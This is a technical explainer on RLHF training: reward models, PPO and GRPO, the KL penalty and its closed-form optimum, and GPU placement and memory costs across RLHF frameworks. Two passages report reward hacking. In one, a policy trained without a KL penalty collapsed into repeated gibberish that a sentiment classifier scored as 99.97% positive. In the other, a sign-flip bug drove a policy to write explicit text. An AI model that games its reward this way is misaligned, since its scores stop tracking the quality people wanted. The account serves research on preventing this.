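# Reward models, policies and the KL penalty in large-scale RLHF

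## What are the models in an RLHF run, and what does the KL penalty do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. RLHF comes later and shifts the model toward responses that people prefer. People cannot grade millions of responses during training, so another network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and grades the responses instead. Its predictions are imperfect, and training hard enough against them ends up rewarding responses that it wrongly scores highly. Most RLHF runs therefore also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence,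 which is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that most later systems follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3, which was already pretrained, on these answers with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts.

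Next, labelers compared several responses to the same prompt and ranked them. They ranked the responses instead of grading them because people grade inconsistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had tried scores from 1 to 10 and found that two good labelers often used the scale differently, and that scores drifted as the model's outputs changed.

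To turn comparisons into a score, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y) and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

The reward model is a language model whose output layer produces a single number, the response's score. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training because a single pass over shuffled pairs made the reward model overfit.

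The formula uses only differences between scores, so the score has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of 0.

In a cross-validation test, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training group 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But most of the comparison data came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so these figures mostly measure accuracy on text from those models, not on the different text that reinforcement learning later produces.

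### Four models, two of them in training

The reinforcement learning stage repeats a loop in which the language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, other models assess the responses, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response sampled from it for training is called a rollout. The classic version of the loop uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) and involves four models.

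| Model | Weights during the run | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | the rollouts |
| Critic | trained | a prediction, at each token, of the reward to come |
| Reward model | frozen | one score for the finished response |
| Reference model | frozen | the probability of each rollout token under an earlier policy, usually the SFT model |

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a frozen reward model gives the policy a fixed target. The critic has to keep learning because it predicts how well the *current* policy will do, which changes with every update. The reference model must stay frozen to mark where the policy began. A frozen model also needs less memory, since it only processes text, while a trained model has to store gradients and the optimizer's running statistics as well.

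The critic reduces noise in the updates by estimating what the policy usually scores on a given prompt. If a response scores 2, the policy should produce more like it only if it usually scores lower on that prompt. The advantage is the actual score minus the critic's estimate. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage.

PPO itself limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, but the batch reflects the policy as it was before those steps. For each token, PPO tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability before the update. With the usual clipping limit of ε = 0.2, a token with positive advantage adds no further gain to the objective once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with negative advantage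 adds none once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the full gradient still applies, so the clip never blocks a correction. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit and 0.82 with the clip at 0.2. The networks were tiny and the tasks were far from language modeling, so these results are little evidence about language models, but RLHF with PPO uses the same clip.

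Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, keeps a clip of the same kind and throws out the critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses the group itself as the expectation:

advantage of response i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of four attempts at a math problem is correct, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. More generally, *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. GRPO still saves substantial resources by omitting the critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3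 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as big as the policy. However, because GRPO compares finished responses, it treats every token in a response alike, whereas a critic can assign credit token by token.

The math example needed no reward model because a program compared the answer with the known one. This kind of reward is called verifiable, and other examples are code that must pass unit tests and proofs that a proof checker must accept. A learned reward comes from a model of preferences, whether people or an AI system supplied them. The loop is otherwise the same for both kinds of reward. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization, in which the measured score rises while real quality falls. A reason to believe this is that an answer check, unlike a reward model,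 works as well on strange text as on ordinary text.

### The objective and its optimum

Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. The standard RLHF objective is to choose the π that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β sets the price of drift. In practice a run estimates the divergence from sampled rollouts, using the token probabilities that the reference model supplies.

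The order of the two distributions matters because the KL divergence averages over the policy's responses. The penalty is therefore large when the policy often produces something the reference model almost never would. Raising a one-in-a-million response to a probability of one half gives a divergence of about 6.2 nats. Dropping responses adds much less. A policy that dropped responses making up half of the reference model's probability, and kept the rest in proportion, would have a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore discourages strange text strongly but discourages the policy from losing variety rather weakly.

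This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average, over the policy's responses, of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). That gives

log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

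The quantity in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it sums to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing it by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution, which we can call π_opt, and leaves a leftover term −log Z(x). What remains to minimize is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence the best policy is π_opt itself:

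π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

To get the optimal policy, we multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model because it sums over every possible response, so training has to approach the optimum by sampling and small updates.

To see how β acts, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives the worse one, with reward 0, a probability of 0.9 and the better one, with reward 1, a probability of 0.1. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 · exp(0) = 0.9 and 0.1 · exp(2) ≈ 0.74. After rescaling, the better response has a probability of about 0.45, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.41 nats. At β = 0.1, the better response's weight is 0.1 · exp(10) ≈ 2,203, its probability is about 0.9996, and the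 KL divergence is about 2.30 nats. The maximum in this example is log 10 ≈ 2.303 nats, reached when the policy always gives the better response.

The penalized optimum only reweights responses the reference model could already produce, because a response with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability however high its reward. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, which suits Bradley–Terry scores because they have no fixed zero. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β copied from one project to another means little unless the reward scales match. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples.

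The formula also shows how errors in the reward model affect the optimal policy, which multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(difference in reward/β). If the reward model in the toy case mistakenly gave the reward of 1 to the worse response, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 7 at β = 0.5.

A run may not reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues used a small model and a known reward, so they could estimate the best achievable reward at moderate KL values. After two million sampled continuations, their policies fell well short of that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The length of a run therefore also limits how far the policy drifts, whatever the value of β.

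### Why pay for staying close

The KL penalty is older than RLHF on language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to write melodies and to generate molecules as strings of characters. They pretrained each network on data, kept a fixed copy, and then trained the network further with rewards such as rules of music theory, while penalizing KL divergence from the copy. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the KL divergence, so c plays the same role as β. They used the penalty because hand-written rewards can rarely be trusted fully, the data contain knowledge that the rewards leave out, and the penalty favors varied output.

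Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model, and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons. This gave them more reason to distrust the reward. The reward model had learned from samples of the starting model, so they wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. They also relied on the penalty to keep continuations fluent, coherent and on topic, while labelers judged qualities such as positive tone.

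When the team trained a policy to score well on a sentiment classifier with no KL penalty, the policy answered quite different story openings with the same string, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with the same score. So the KL penalty had kept the text readable by keeping the policy close to a model of real language, which a bonus for randomness does not do.

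The KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, but a policy there can still write plenty of bad text in fluent language. An accident in the same project showed this. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in such a way that training rewarded the lowest-rated text while still pulling toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote only explicit text, all of it coherent.

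Staying close to the starting model might also preserve abilities it already had, but the early evidence is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues added a per-token KL penalty, mainly to limit overoptimization of the reward model. At the strength they used, the penalty did not stop their policies from getting worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They largely fixed this by mixing pretraining updates into the run.

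### Three distances that are easy to confuse

Jaques and colleagues penalized divergence from a fixed starting model, and noted that an earlier method had instead penalized divergence from the policy at the *previous iteration*. Distance from the reference model accumulates over the whole run, while distance from the pre-update policy, which PPO's clip restrains, resets to zero at each update. For example, 26 updates that each raise a token's probability by 20% multiply it more than a hundredfold. The notation can be confusing because Schulman and colleagues also used β for the coefficient of a KL penalty, which they tried in place of the clip, but their penalty measured divergence from the pre-update policy. GRPO can use both restraints at once. The objective printed in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has both a clip against the old policy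 and a KL penalty against the reference model.

The remaining distance is between the policy and the behavior policy, the version that generated the rollouts. In PPO's original form, the behavior policy and the pre-update policy were the same, but in large runs they differ. Rollouts may be several updates old when they are used for training, which is called staleness. Generation also usually happens in an inference engine, software built for fast sampling, while a separate training engine computes gradients. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model and shows that they give the same tokens slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. Even fresh rollouts therefore come from a somewhat different policy than the one in training, as *Rethinking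 Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) writes the importance ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy, as the product of one factor for the engine mismatch and one for staleness.

In a hypothetical example, the inference engine samples a token with probability 0.20, while the training engine, using the same weights, computes 0.22. After a few gradient steps, the policy gives the token a probability of 0.25, and the reference model gives it 0.05. The ratio for the update is 0.25/0.22 ≈ 1.14, which is within PPO's limit of 1.2, but the importance ratio is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, which exceeds it. The KL penalty uses the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, which is log(0.25/0.05) ≈ 1.61.

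Papers disagree on whether the clip should use 1.14 or 1.25. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, argued that the "old" policy has two separable uses. Correcting for which policy generated the data requires the behavior policy, but limiting the size of an update can use any recent policy. On 16 video games, separating the two let PPO tolerate data about eight iterations old with little loss in performance. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for language models, moving the limit from the behavior policy to a recomputed one made a stable run collapse as the mismatch between engines grew. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2021 experiments delayed the data on purpose and had no mismatch between engines. Even in those experiments, tying the limit to the behavior policy improved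 stability once the data were very stale.

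## How are the models placed on GPUs and coordinated in one training step?

A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while the A100 and H100 GPUs that most RLHF teams use typically have 80 GB of memory. Even one frozen model of this size needs at least two GPUs, and PPO needs four models, two of them in training. RLHF software controls which GPUs hold which models, when each model runs, and how its results reach the others. These choices largely determine how much GPU memory and time a KL penalty takes, because the penalty needs a reference model to process every rollout.

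### One batch through a synchronous step

In a synchronous run, each step finishes before the next one starts, so the policy always generates with its newest weights. Some systems overlap steps to save time, but this can mean generating with older weights. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu et al., 2024) divides a step into generation, preparation and training. Its test batches had 1,024 prompts, and each prompt and response was 1,024 tokens long.

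In the generation stage, the policy receives the prompts and writes the responses one token at a time. For each new token, the GPUs have to read all the model's weights from memory. If eight GPUs share a 70B policy and each reads 3 terabytes per second, reading the weights once takes about 6 milliseconds, so a response of 1,024 tokens takes at least 6 seconds. Memory speed therefore limits generation, whereas arithmetic speed limits training, as *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes. The stage outputs the response tokens, usually with the log-probability that the inference engine gave each one.

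In the preparation stage, the reward model, the reference model and the critic all process the prompts and responses. Because the text already exists, each model can process all the tokens of a response in a single forward pass. The reward model returns one score per response, while the reference model and the critic each return one number per response token. A reward model that generates a written judgment would need its own generation stage. None of the three models depends on another's output, so they can run at the same time if they are on different GPUs. *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the policy also makes a forward pass at this stage. This gives the trainer log-probabilities from its own engine, which differ slightly from those of the inference engine.

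All this is very little data. At 4 bytes per number, the token IDs for the whole batch take about 8 MB, the reference log-probabilities about 4 MB, the critic's predictions another 4 MB, and the scores 4 KB. The reference model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, which would come to about 420 GB for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but the KL penalty can work with only the probability of the token the policy chose. The largest transfer is the policy itself, at 140 GB.

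The next task is to compute the advantages, which takes some simple arithmetic and no model. PPO usually does this with generalized advantage estimation. For each token t, it first computes how much better things went than the critic expected:

δ(t) = reward(t) + γ · V(t+1) − V(t),

where V is the critic's prediction and γ is a discount factor, usually 1 for language models. It then works backward from the last token, adding a share λ of the later surprises:

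advantage(t) = δ(t) + γ · λ · advantage(t+1).

Suppose a response has three tokens, the reward model gives it a score of 2, and the critic's predictions were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8. Without the KL penalty, only the last token has a reward. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the surprises are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantages are about 0.95, 0.79 and 0.20. In the version of PPO that Besta and colleagues describe, each token's reward also includes a KL penalty of −β times the token's log-ratio of policy to reference, so the advantages can't be computed until all three models in the preparation stage have finished.

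The training stage updates the policy and the critic. The two updates don't depend on each other, so they can also run in parallel. Sheng and colleagues made eight updates per batch, reusing the same scores and reference log-probabilities. The new policy weights must then reach the inference engine before the next step begins.

Generation is usually the longest part of a step. Xiao and colleagues found that it took more than 85% of a step in DeepSpeed-Chat, an early Microsoft framework, while training took about 10%. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for Nvidia's framework with a 70B policy and a 70B critic on 96 H100 GPUs. A step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds for generation and 8.5 for training.

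The stages can overlap. Responses differ in length, so a system can score the short ones while the policy is still generating the long ones. Besta and colleagues call this stage fusion, and cite RLHFuse, which raised throughput by up to 3.7 times by combining stage fusion with interleaved training of the policy and critic. The step stays synchronous because no rollout comes from old weights. Shen and colleagues used a simpler method, which gives more prompts to the GPUs that finish early.

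### How much memory do four 70B models need?

A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. For a model in training, the usual count is 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, which accumulates the small updates
- 8 bytes for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps.

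This agrees with the estimate by Xiao and colleagues that a model in training takes about eight times the memory of one that only runs forward passes. The exact figure depends on the numerical precision. Sheng and colleagues kept gradients in 32 bits, which would raise the total to 18 bytes per parameter.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70B policy and a critic of the same size need 1,120 GB each. The reward model and the reference model need 140 GB each. The total is 2,520 GB, which requires at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB each before the run processes any tokens.

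Processing tokens also takes memory. Training stores activations, the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. Generation stores a key-value (KV) cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them for each new one. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, typical of a 70B model, needs about 5.4 GB of cache for one rollout of 2,048 tokens. Many models share the cached values among groups of attention heads, which can cut this to about 0.7 GB, but a batch of 1,024 rollouts would still need almost 700 GB. If the cache doesn't fit, the policy has to generate the batch in several waves.

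To fit the models on GPUs, developers split the work in a few standard ways. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. ZeRO splits the batch as data parallelism does, but also divides the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs, which fetch missing weights when they need them. Dividing the model in any of these ways saves memory on each GPU but requires more communication.

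### Early placements

By 2023, most frameworks used colocated placement, in which all the models share the same GPUs and run in turn. Sharing keeps the GPUs busy in every stage but leaves less memory for each model. Xiao and colleagues proposed giving the reward model and the reference model separate halves of the cluster, so they could run in parallel without each using memory on every GPU. They warned against giving all four models their own GPUs, because most of the GPUs would then sit idle while the policy generated.

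Sheng and colleagues compared three frameworks that had each settled on a different arrangement:

| Framework | Placement | Policy weights for training and generation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | all four models on the same GPUs | one copy, rearranged between stages |
| OpenRLHF | each model on its own GPUs | two copies on different GPUs, synchronized every step |
| NeMo-Aligner | policy with reference model; critic with reward model | one copy, split the same way in both stages |

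DeepSpeed-Chat's main contribution was a "hybrid engine" that trains the policy with ZeRO and switches to tensor parallelism for generation. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) reports that 64 GPUs could train a 13B model in 1.25 hours and a 175B model in under a day. *OpenRLHF* (2024) instead combines existing tools. It spreads models of more than 70B parameters across GPUs with Ray, a general system for distributed programs, and generates with vLLM, an inference engine. This lets developers use the best software for each job, but the system has to send the policy's weights from the training GPUs to the generation GPUs. Sheng and colleagues report that this transfer could take up to 36.4% of a step for a 70B policy.

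The policy and the reference model have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so NeMo-Aligner runs them as one job. It keeps the reference weights in CPU memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than GPU memory. To compute reference log-probabilities, the job swaps the reference weights in and the policy's weights out, runs the forward pass, and swaps them back. The critic and the reward model share a job in the same way.

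The swap should be quick at this scale. In the 70B run above, 64 of the GPUs held the policy, so each had about 2.2 GB of its weights. At an assumed 25 GB per second between CPU and GPU, moving that much takes about a tenth of a second in each direction. The reference model then uses no GPU memory for most of the step, although its forward pass still takes as long as before.

The two jobs exchange data while both keep working, so neither should have to wait for the other. Shen and colleagues therefore sized them by two rules:

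time for reward scores + critic predictions ≈ time for generation + reference log-probabilities

time for critic training ≤ time for policy training + loading the new weights for generation.

If the first rule holds, the scores for one group of rollouts are ready by the time the policy has generated the next, and if the second holds, the critic finishes learning before the policy is ready to generate again. Because the policy job has more to do, Shen and colleagues gave it twice as many GPUs as the critic job. In the 53.7-second step, the policy job waited only 0.01 seconds for the critic. With a larger batch and eight times as many GPUs, though, the average wait rose to 1.7 seconds of a 56.9-second step, probably because generation had sped up more than the critic's work.

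### Flexible placement in HybridFlow

In the early frameworks, the placement was hard to change. Each model ran its own program, which contained the instructions for sending data to the other models, so moving one model or changing the algorithm meant rewriting the other models' programs. In HybridFlow, whose open-source version is called verl, one central program sets the order in which the models run and where their outputs go, while separate programs on each GPU handle the computation within a model. The central program passes along only references to the data, and the data itself travels directly between GPUs. The PPO loop takes eight lines in HybridFlow, and removing the critic mostly means deleting the lines that call it.

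There are 15 ways to divide four models into groups that share GPUs. HybridFlow estimates how long a training step would take with each arrangement and picks the fastest. For each stage of the step, it adds up the times of the models in each group and takes the longest total, since the groups run in parallel. It then adds up the stage times. The search takes at most half an hour.

Training the policy and critic in parallel on separate GPUs saves time only if the work scales badly. Suppose each would take 10 seconds on the whole cluster, or 20 seconds in total if they take turns. If the work scales perfectly, each takes 20 seconds on half the cluster, so running them at the same time saves nothing. If each takes 15 seconds on half the cluster, running them at the same time saves 5 seconds. But splitting the cluster also leaves fewer GPUs for generation, which is usually the longest stage.

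The experiments fit this reasoning. Sheng and colleagues ran PPO with models of 7B to 70B on up to 128 A100 GPUs and compared the placements within the same software. With all four models the same size, colocated placement was fastest from 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, the fixed batch left each GPU with too little work, and separating the models became faster. The NeMo-Aligner arrangement was best for 34B models on 96 and 128 GPUs. For 13B models on 128 GPUs, giving every model its own GPUs was best, with 64 for the policy, 32 for the critic, and 16 each for the reward and reference models.

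The best arrangement also depends on the relative size of the models. With a 13B policy and reference model but a 70B critic and reward model, colocated placement still worked best on up to 64 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, it was best to put the critic alone on half of them and the other three models on the other half. None of the three early frameworks offered this arrangement.

HybridFlow's other main contribution is its method of resharding the policy, which means changing how it is laid out across GPUs between training and generation. The two stages work best with different layouts. On eight GPUs, a 7B model might be split into eight parts for training, but generation is faster with four copies, each split in two, because the copies can work on different responses in parallel. On 16 GPUs, splitting a 7B policy into two parts for generation, instead of the eight used for training, cut generation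 time by 60.3%.

Resharding the policy between training and generation can waste memory. Suppose four GPUs each hold one quarter of the policy for training, and generation needs two copies, each split into halves. The obvious layout puts one copy on GPUs 1 and 2 and the other on GPUs 3 and 4. GPU 2 then needs the second half of the model for generation, but the quarter it trains belongs to the first half, so it has to store both. GPU 3 has to store extra weights too, because it generates with the first half but trains a quarter of the second. HybridFlow instead puts one copy on GPUs 1 and 3 and the other on GPUs 2 and 4. GPUs 1 and 2 then need the first half, GPUs 3 and 4 need the second, and each GPU already holds a quarter of the half it needs. Each GPU fetches only the missing quarter and stores no weights beyond the half it uses for generation.

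If training splits the policy into n parts and generation splits it into m parts, each GPU has to fetch 1/m − 1/n of the model. For a 7B policy with n = 8 and m = 2, that is 5.25 GB out of 14 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat collected the whole model on every GPU before dividing it again, so with 16 GPUs each one fetched about 13 GB. HybridFlow cut the time needed to switch from training to generation by 55.2% on average compared with the other frameworks, and by up to 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds, for 70B models.

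HybridFlow processed between 1.53 and 20.57 times as many tokens per second as the other frameworks. For PPO, it averaged 3.67 times the throughput of DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF and 12.52 times that of NeMo-Aligner. The last figure is weak evidence about NeMo-Aligner's placement, because the version that Sheng and colleagues tested had no KV cache and so generated very slowly. Shen and colleagues describe an engine that does have one. The tests also forced all responses to the same length, which removed the delay from unusually long responses. The results show that placement and resharding strongly affect throughput, but the exact gains are specific to the versions and workloads of 2024.

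### What the reference model costs

In online reinforcement learning, the reference model has to run at every step because the policy keeps producing new text. Methods that learn from a fixed set of responses, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them.

As a rule of thumb, a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and the reference model adds one more. For a policy trained without a critic or reward model, the reference model raises the arithmetic outside generation from three forward passes to four, or by a third. The same counting works for the other setups. The table assumes 70B models, one pass of training over each rollout, and policy log-probabilities that generation produces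 without an extra forward pass.

| Setup | Memory before activations and cache | Forward-pass equivalents per token, without generation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 2,520 GB | 9 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 1,400 GB | 5 |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | 1,260 GB | 4 |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward and no reference model | 1,120 GB | 3 |

Dropping the critic saves far more than dropping the reference model. It removes 1,120 GB and 4 of the 9 units of arithmetic, because the critic makes predictions and then trains on the results. A run that keeps a critic can save almost as much if the policy and critic share one network with two output layers. However, Besta and colleagues point out that the two training objectives may then pull the shared weights in different directions.

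The reference model's compute and memory use never increase in this table, but its share of the total grows as other models are removed. In PPO, it uses 1 of 9 units of arithmetic and under 6% of the memory. In GRPO with a verifiable reward, it uses 1 of 4 units and 11% of the memory, and is the only extra model left to remove. The case for dropping it to save resources is therefore much stronger in recent reasoning recipes than it was for InstructGPT. Training several times on each rollout weakens this case because the reference log-probabilities need computing only once. With four training passes, the reference model adds 1 unit to the 12 used for training.

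Measured overhead varies more than this count suggests. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models of 2B to 8B parameters with GRPO. A step took 123.5 seconds without a KL penalty and 169.5 seconds with one, an increase of 37.2%. This is surprisingly high, since one would expect an increase well below a third when generation takes up most of each step and a reference model adds no arithmetic to it. The reference model also stayed in GPU memory throughout, taking up about 16 GB per GPU for an 8B model, which may have slowed down other parts of the step.

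The timings from NeMo-Aligner suggest a much lower overhead. In the 53.7-second step, computing log-probabilities took 4.0 seconds, and tasks missing from the published breakdown took another 2.3 seconds of the rollout stage. Even if all 6.3 seconds were due to the reference model, that would be only 12% of the step. The two results don't conflict, because the NeMo-Aligner run used larger models, a critic, and a reference model that stayed in CPU memory when idle. They show that a KL penalty can add fairly little time if it is implemented carefully, and that the overhead measured in one system doesn't reliably predict the overhead in another.

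Besta and colleagues note that because the reference model is frozen, developers can also save by running it on cheaper GPUs or quantizing it (storing its weights with fewer bits). Quantizing a 70B reference model to 8 bits would halve its size to 70 GB. But it would also change the model's probabilities slightly, so the policy would appear to have drifted before training began.

### What current frameworks do

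Early frameworks fixed which GPUs each model ran on, but most newer ones let users choose. According to the 2026 survey by Besta and colleagues, OpenRLHF, verl, NeMo RL, slime and ROLL let users assign GPUs to each model explicitly. They typically combine a training library such as Megatron or PyTorch's FSDP, which works much like ZeRO, with a separate inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. Simpler libraries such as TRL offer less control over placement but are easier to use, and Besta and colleagues recommend them for small experiments.

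Some newer systems also choose placements for mixed hardware. HetRL, which He and colleagues built on top of verl, divides PPO into six tasks: generation, three forward passes and two updates. It searches for a good way to assign these tasks to GPUs of different types, possibly in different data centers. A slower GPU might run the reference model while the fastest ones train the policy. In tests that used 20,000 GPU-hours, HetRL processed on average 3.17 times as many tokens per second as existing systems, and at most 9.17 times. Those systems assume identical GPUs with fast connections, so the gain would probably be smaller on a uniform cluster.

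For runs that spend most of their time on generation, Besta and colleagues recommend disaggregated placement, with separate GPUs for generation and training. They stress that separation by itself saves no time, because if every stage still waits for the one before it, each group of GPUs sits idle while the other works.

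## How large should the reward model be, and how is it served?

In the memory estimates above, all four models have 70 billion parameters, but the reward model doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. A larger reward model usually predicts preferences more accurately but takes more compute at every step. In PPO, its size can also determine the size of the critic, since some teams initialize the critic from a copy of the reward model.

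### Sizes in practice

InstructGPT used a single 6B reward model for policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. Ouyang and colleagues found that a 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss but trained less stably. This made it a poor starting point for the critic, which they initialized from the reward model. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. The smaller size also saved a lot of memory, since by the count above, the reward model and critic together need 108 GB at 6B and 3,150 GB at 175B.

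By contrast, *Llama 2* (2023) describes reward models that Meta started from checkpoints of its chat models, with up to 70B parameters. This was meant to give the reward model the same knowledge as the policy, since a reward model without that knowledge may give high scores to made-up claims. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict and it was hard to train a single model to judge both well. Larger reward models were more accurate for the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising after more than 1.4 million comparisons.

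*Llama 2* argues that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the chat model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this idea in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using language models that write their verdicts as text. These judges had 0.6B to 14B parameters and picked the better of two stories. The policies trained with online DPO, in which a policy keeps generating new pairs of responses and learns from the judge's choices. A separate 32B model, trained on Reddit votes, then compared the policies' stories, and these comparisons determined each policy's Elo rating.

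For a 4B policy, larger answer-only judges helped up to 14B. With the 14B judge, the 4B policy reached a rating of 1630, almost as high as the 1645 of an 8B policy with a 4B judge. Enlarging the judge takes fewer resources than doubling the policy. It adds 20 GB of frozen weights, whereas the larger policy adds 64 GB in training and needs more compute to run once finished.

However, accuracy poorly predicted which judge would train the best policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that answered immediately, but the answer-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one 4B reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

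The evidence against reasoning judges is weaker than it looks. The 32B rater was an answer-only model from the same family, so it may favor the same kinds of answers as the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different rater, it favored the policies trained with answer-only judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods. The benefit of size is clearer because it appears when answer-only judges are compared with each other, although the 8B reasoning judge slightly beat the 14B one.

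*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes choosing a 32B generative reward model for storytelling over 7B and 14B versions. The 32B model earned rewards of about 1.0 during its own training, while the smaller ones leveled off at 0.3 to 0.5. This is good evidence that the 32B model learned its training task better, but not that it would train a better storyteller.

### When does scoring become the bottleneck?

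*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) concludes that scoring is probably a very small part of an RLHF step when the reward model is scalar, meaning that it outputs one number after a single forward pass. Batching responses of different lengths can still slow scoring down, because GPUs process a batch as a rectangular block and short responses need padding to match long ones. On a laptop GPU, a small reward model scored 53.7 responses per second in batches of eight with similar lengths, 39.8 when scoring one at a time, and only 10.0 in batches of mixed lengths. The figures would differ on a data-center GPU, but padding wastes compute there too.

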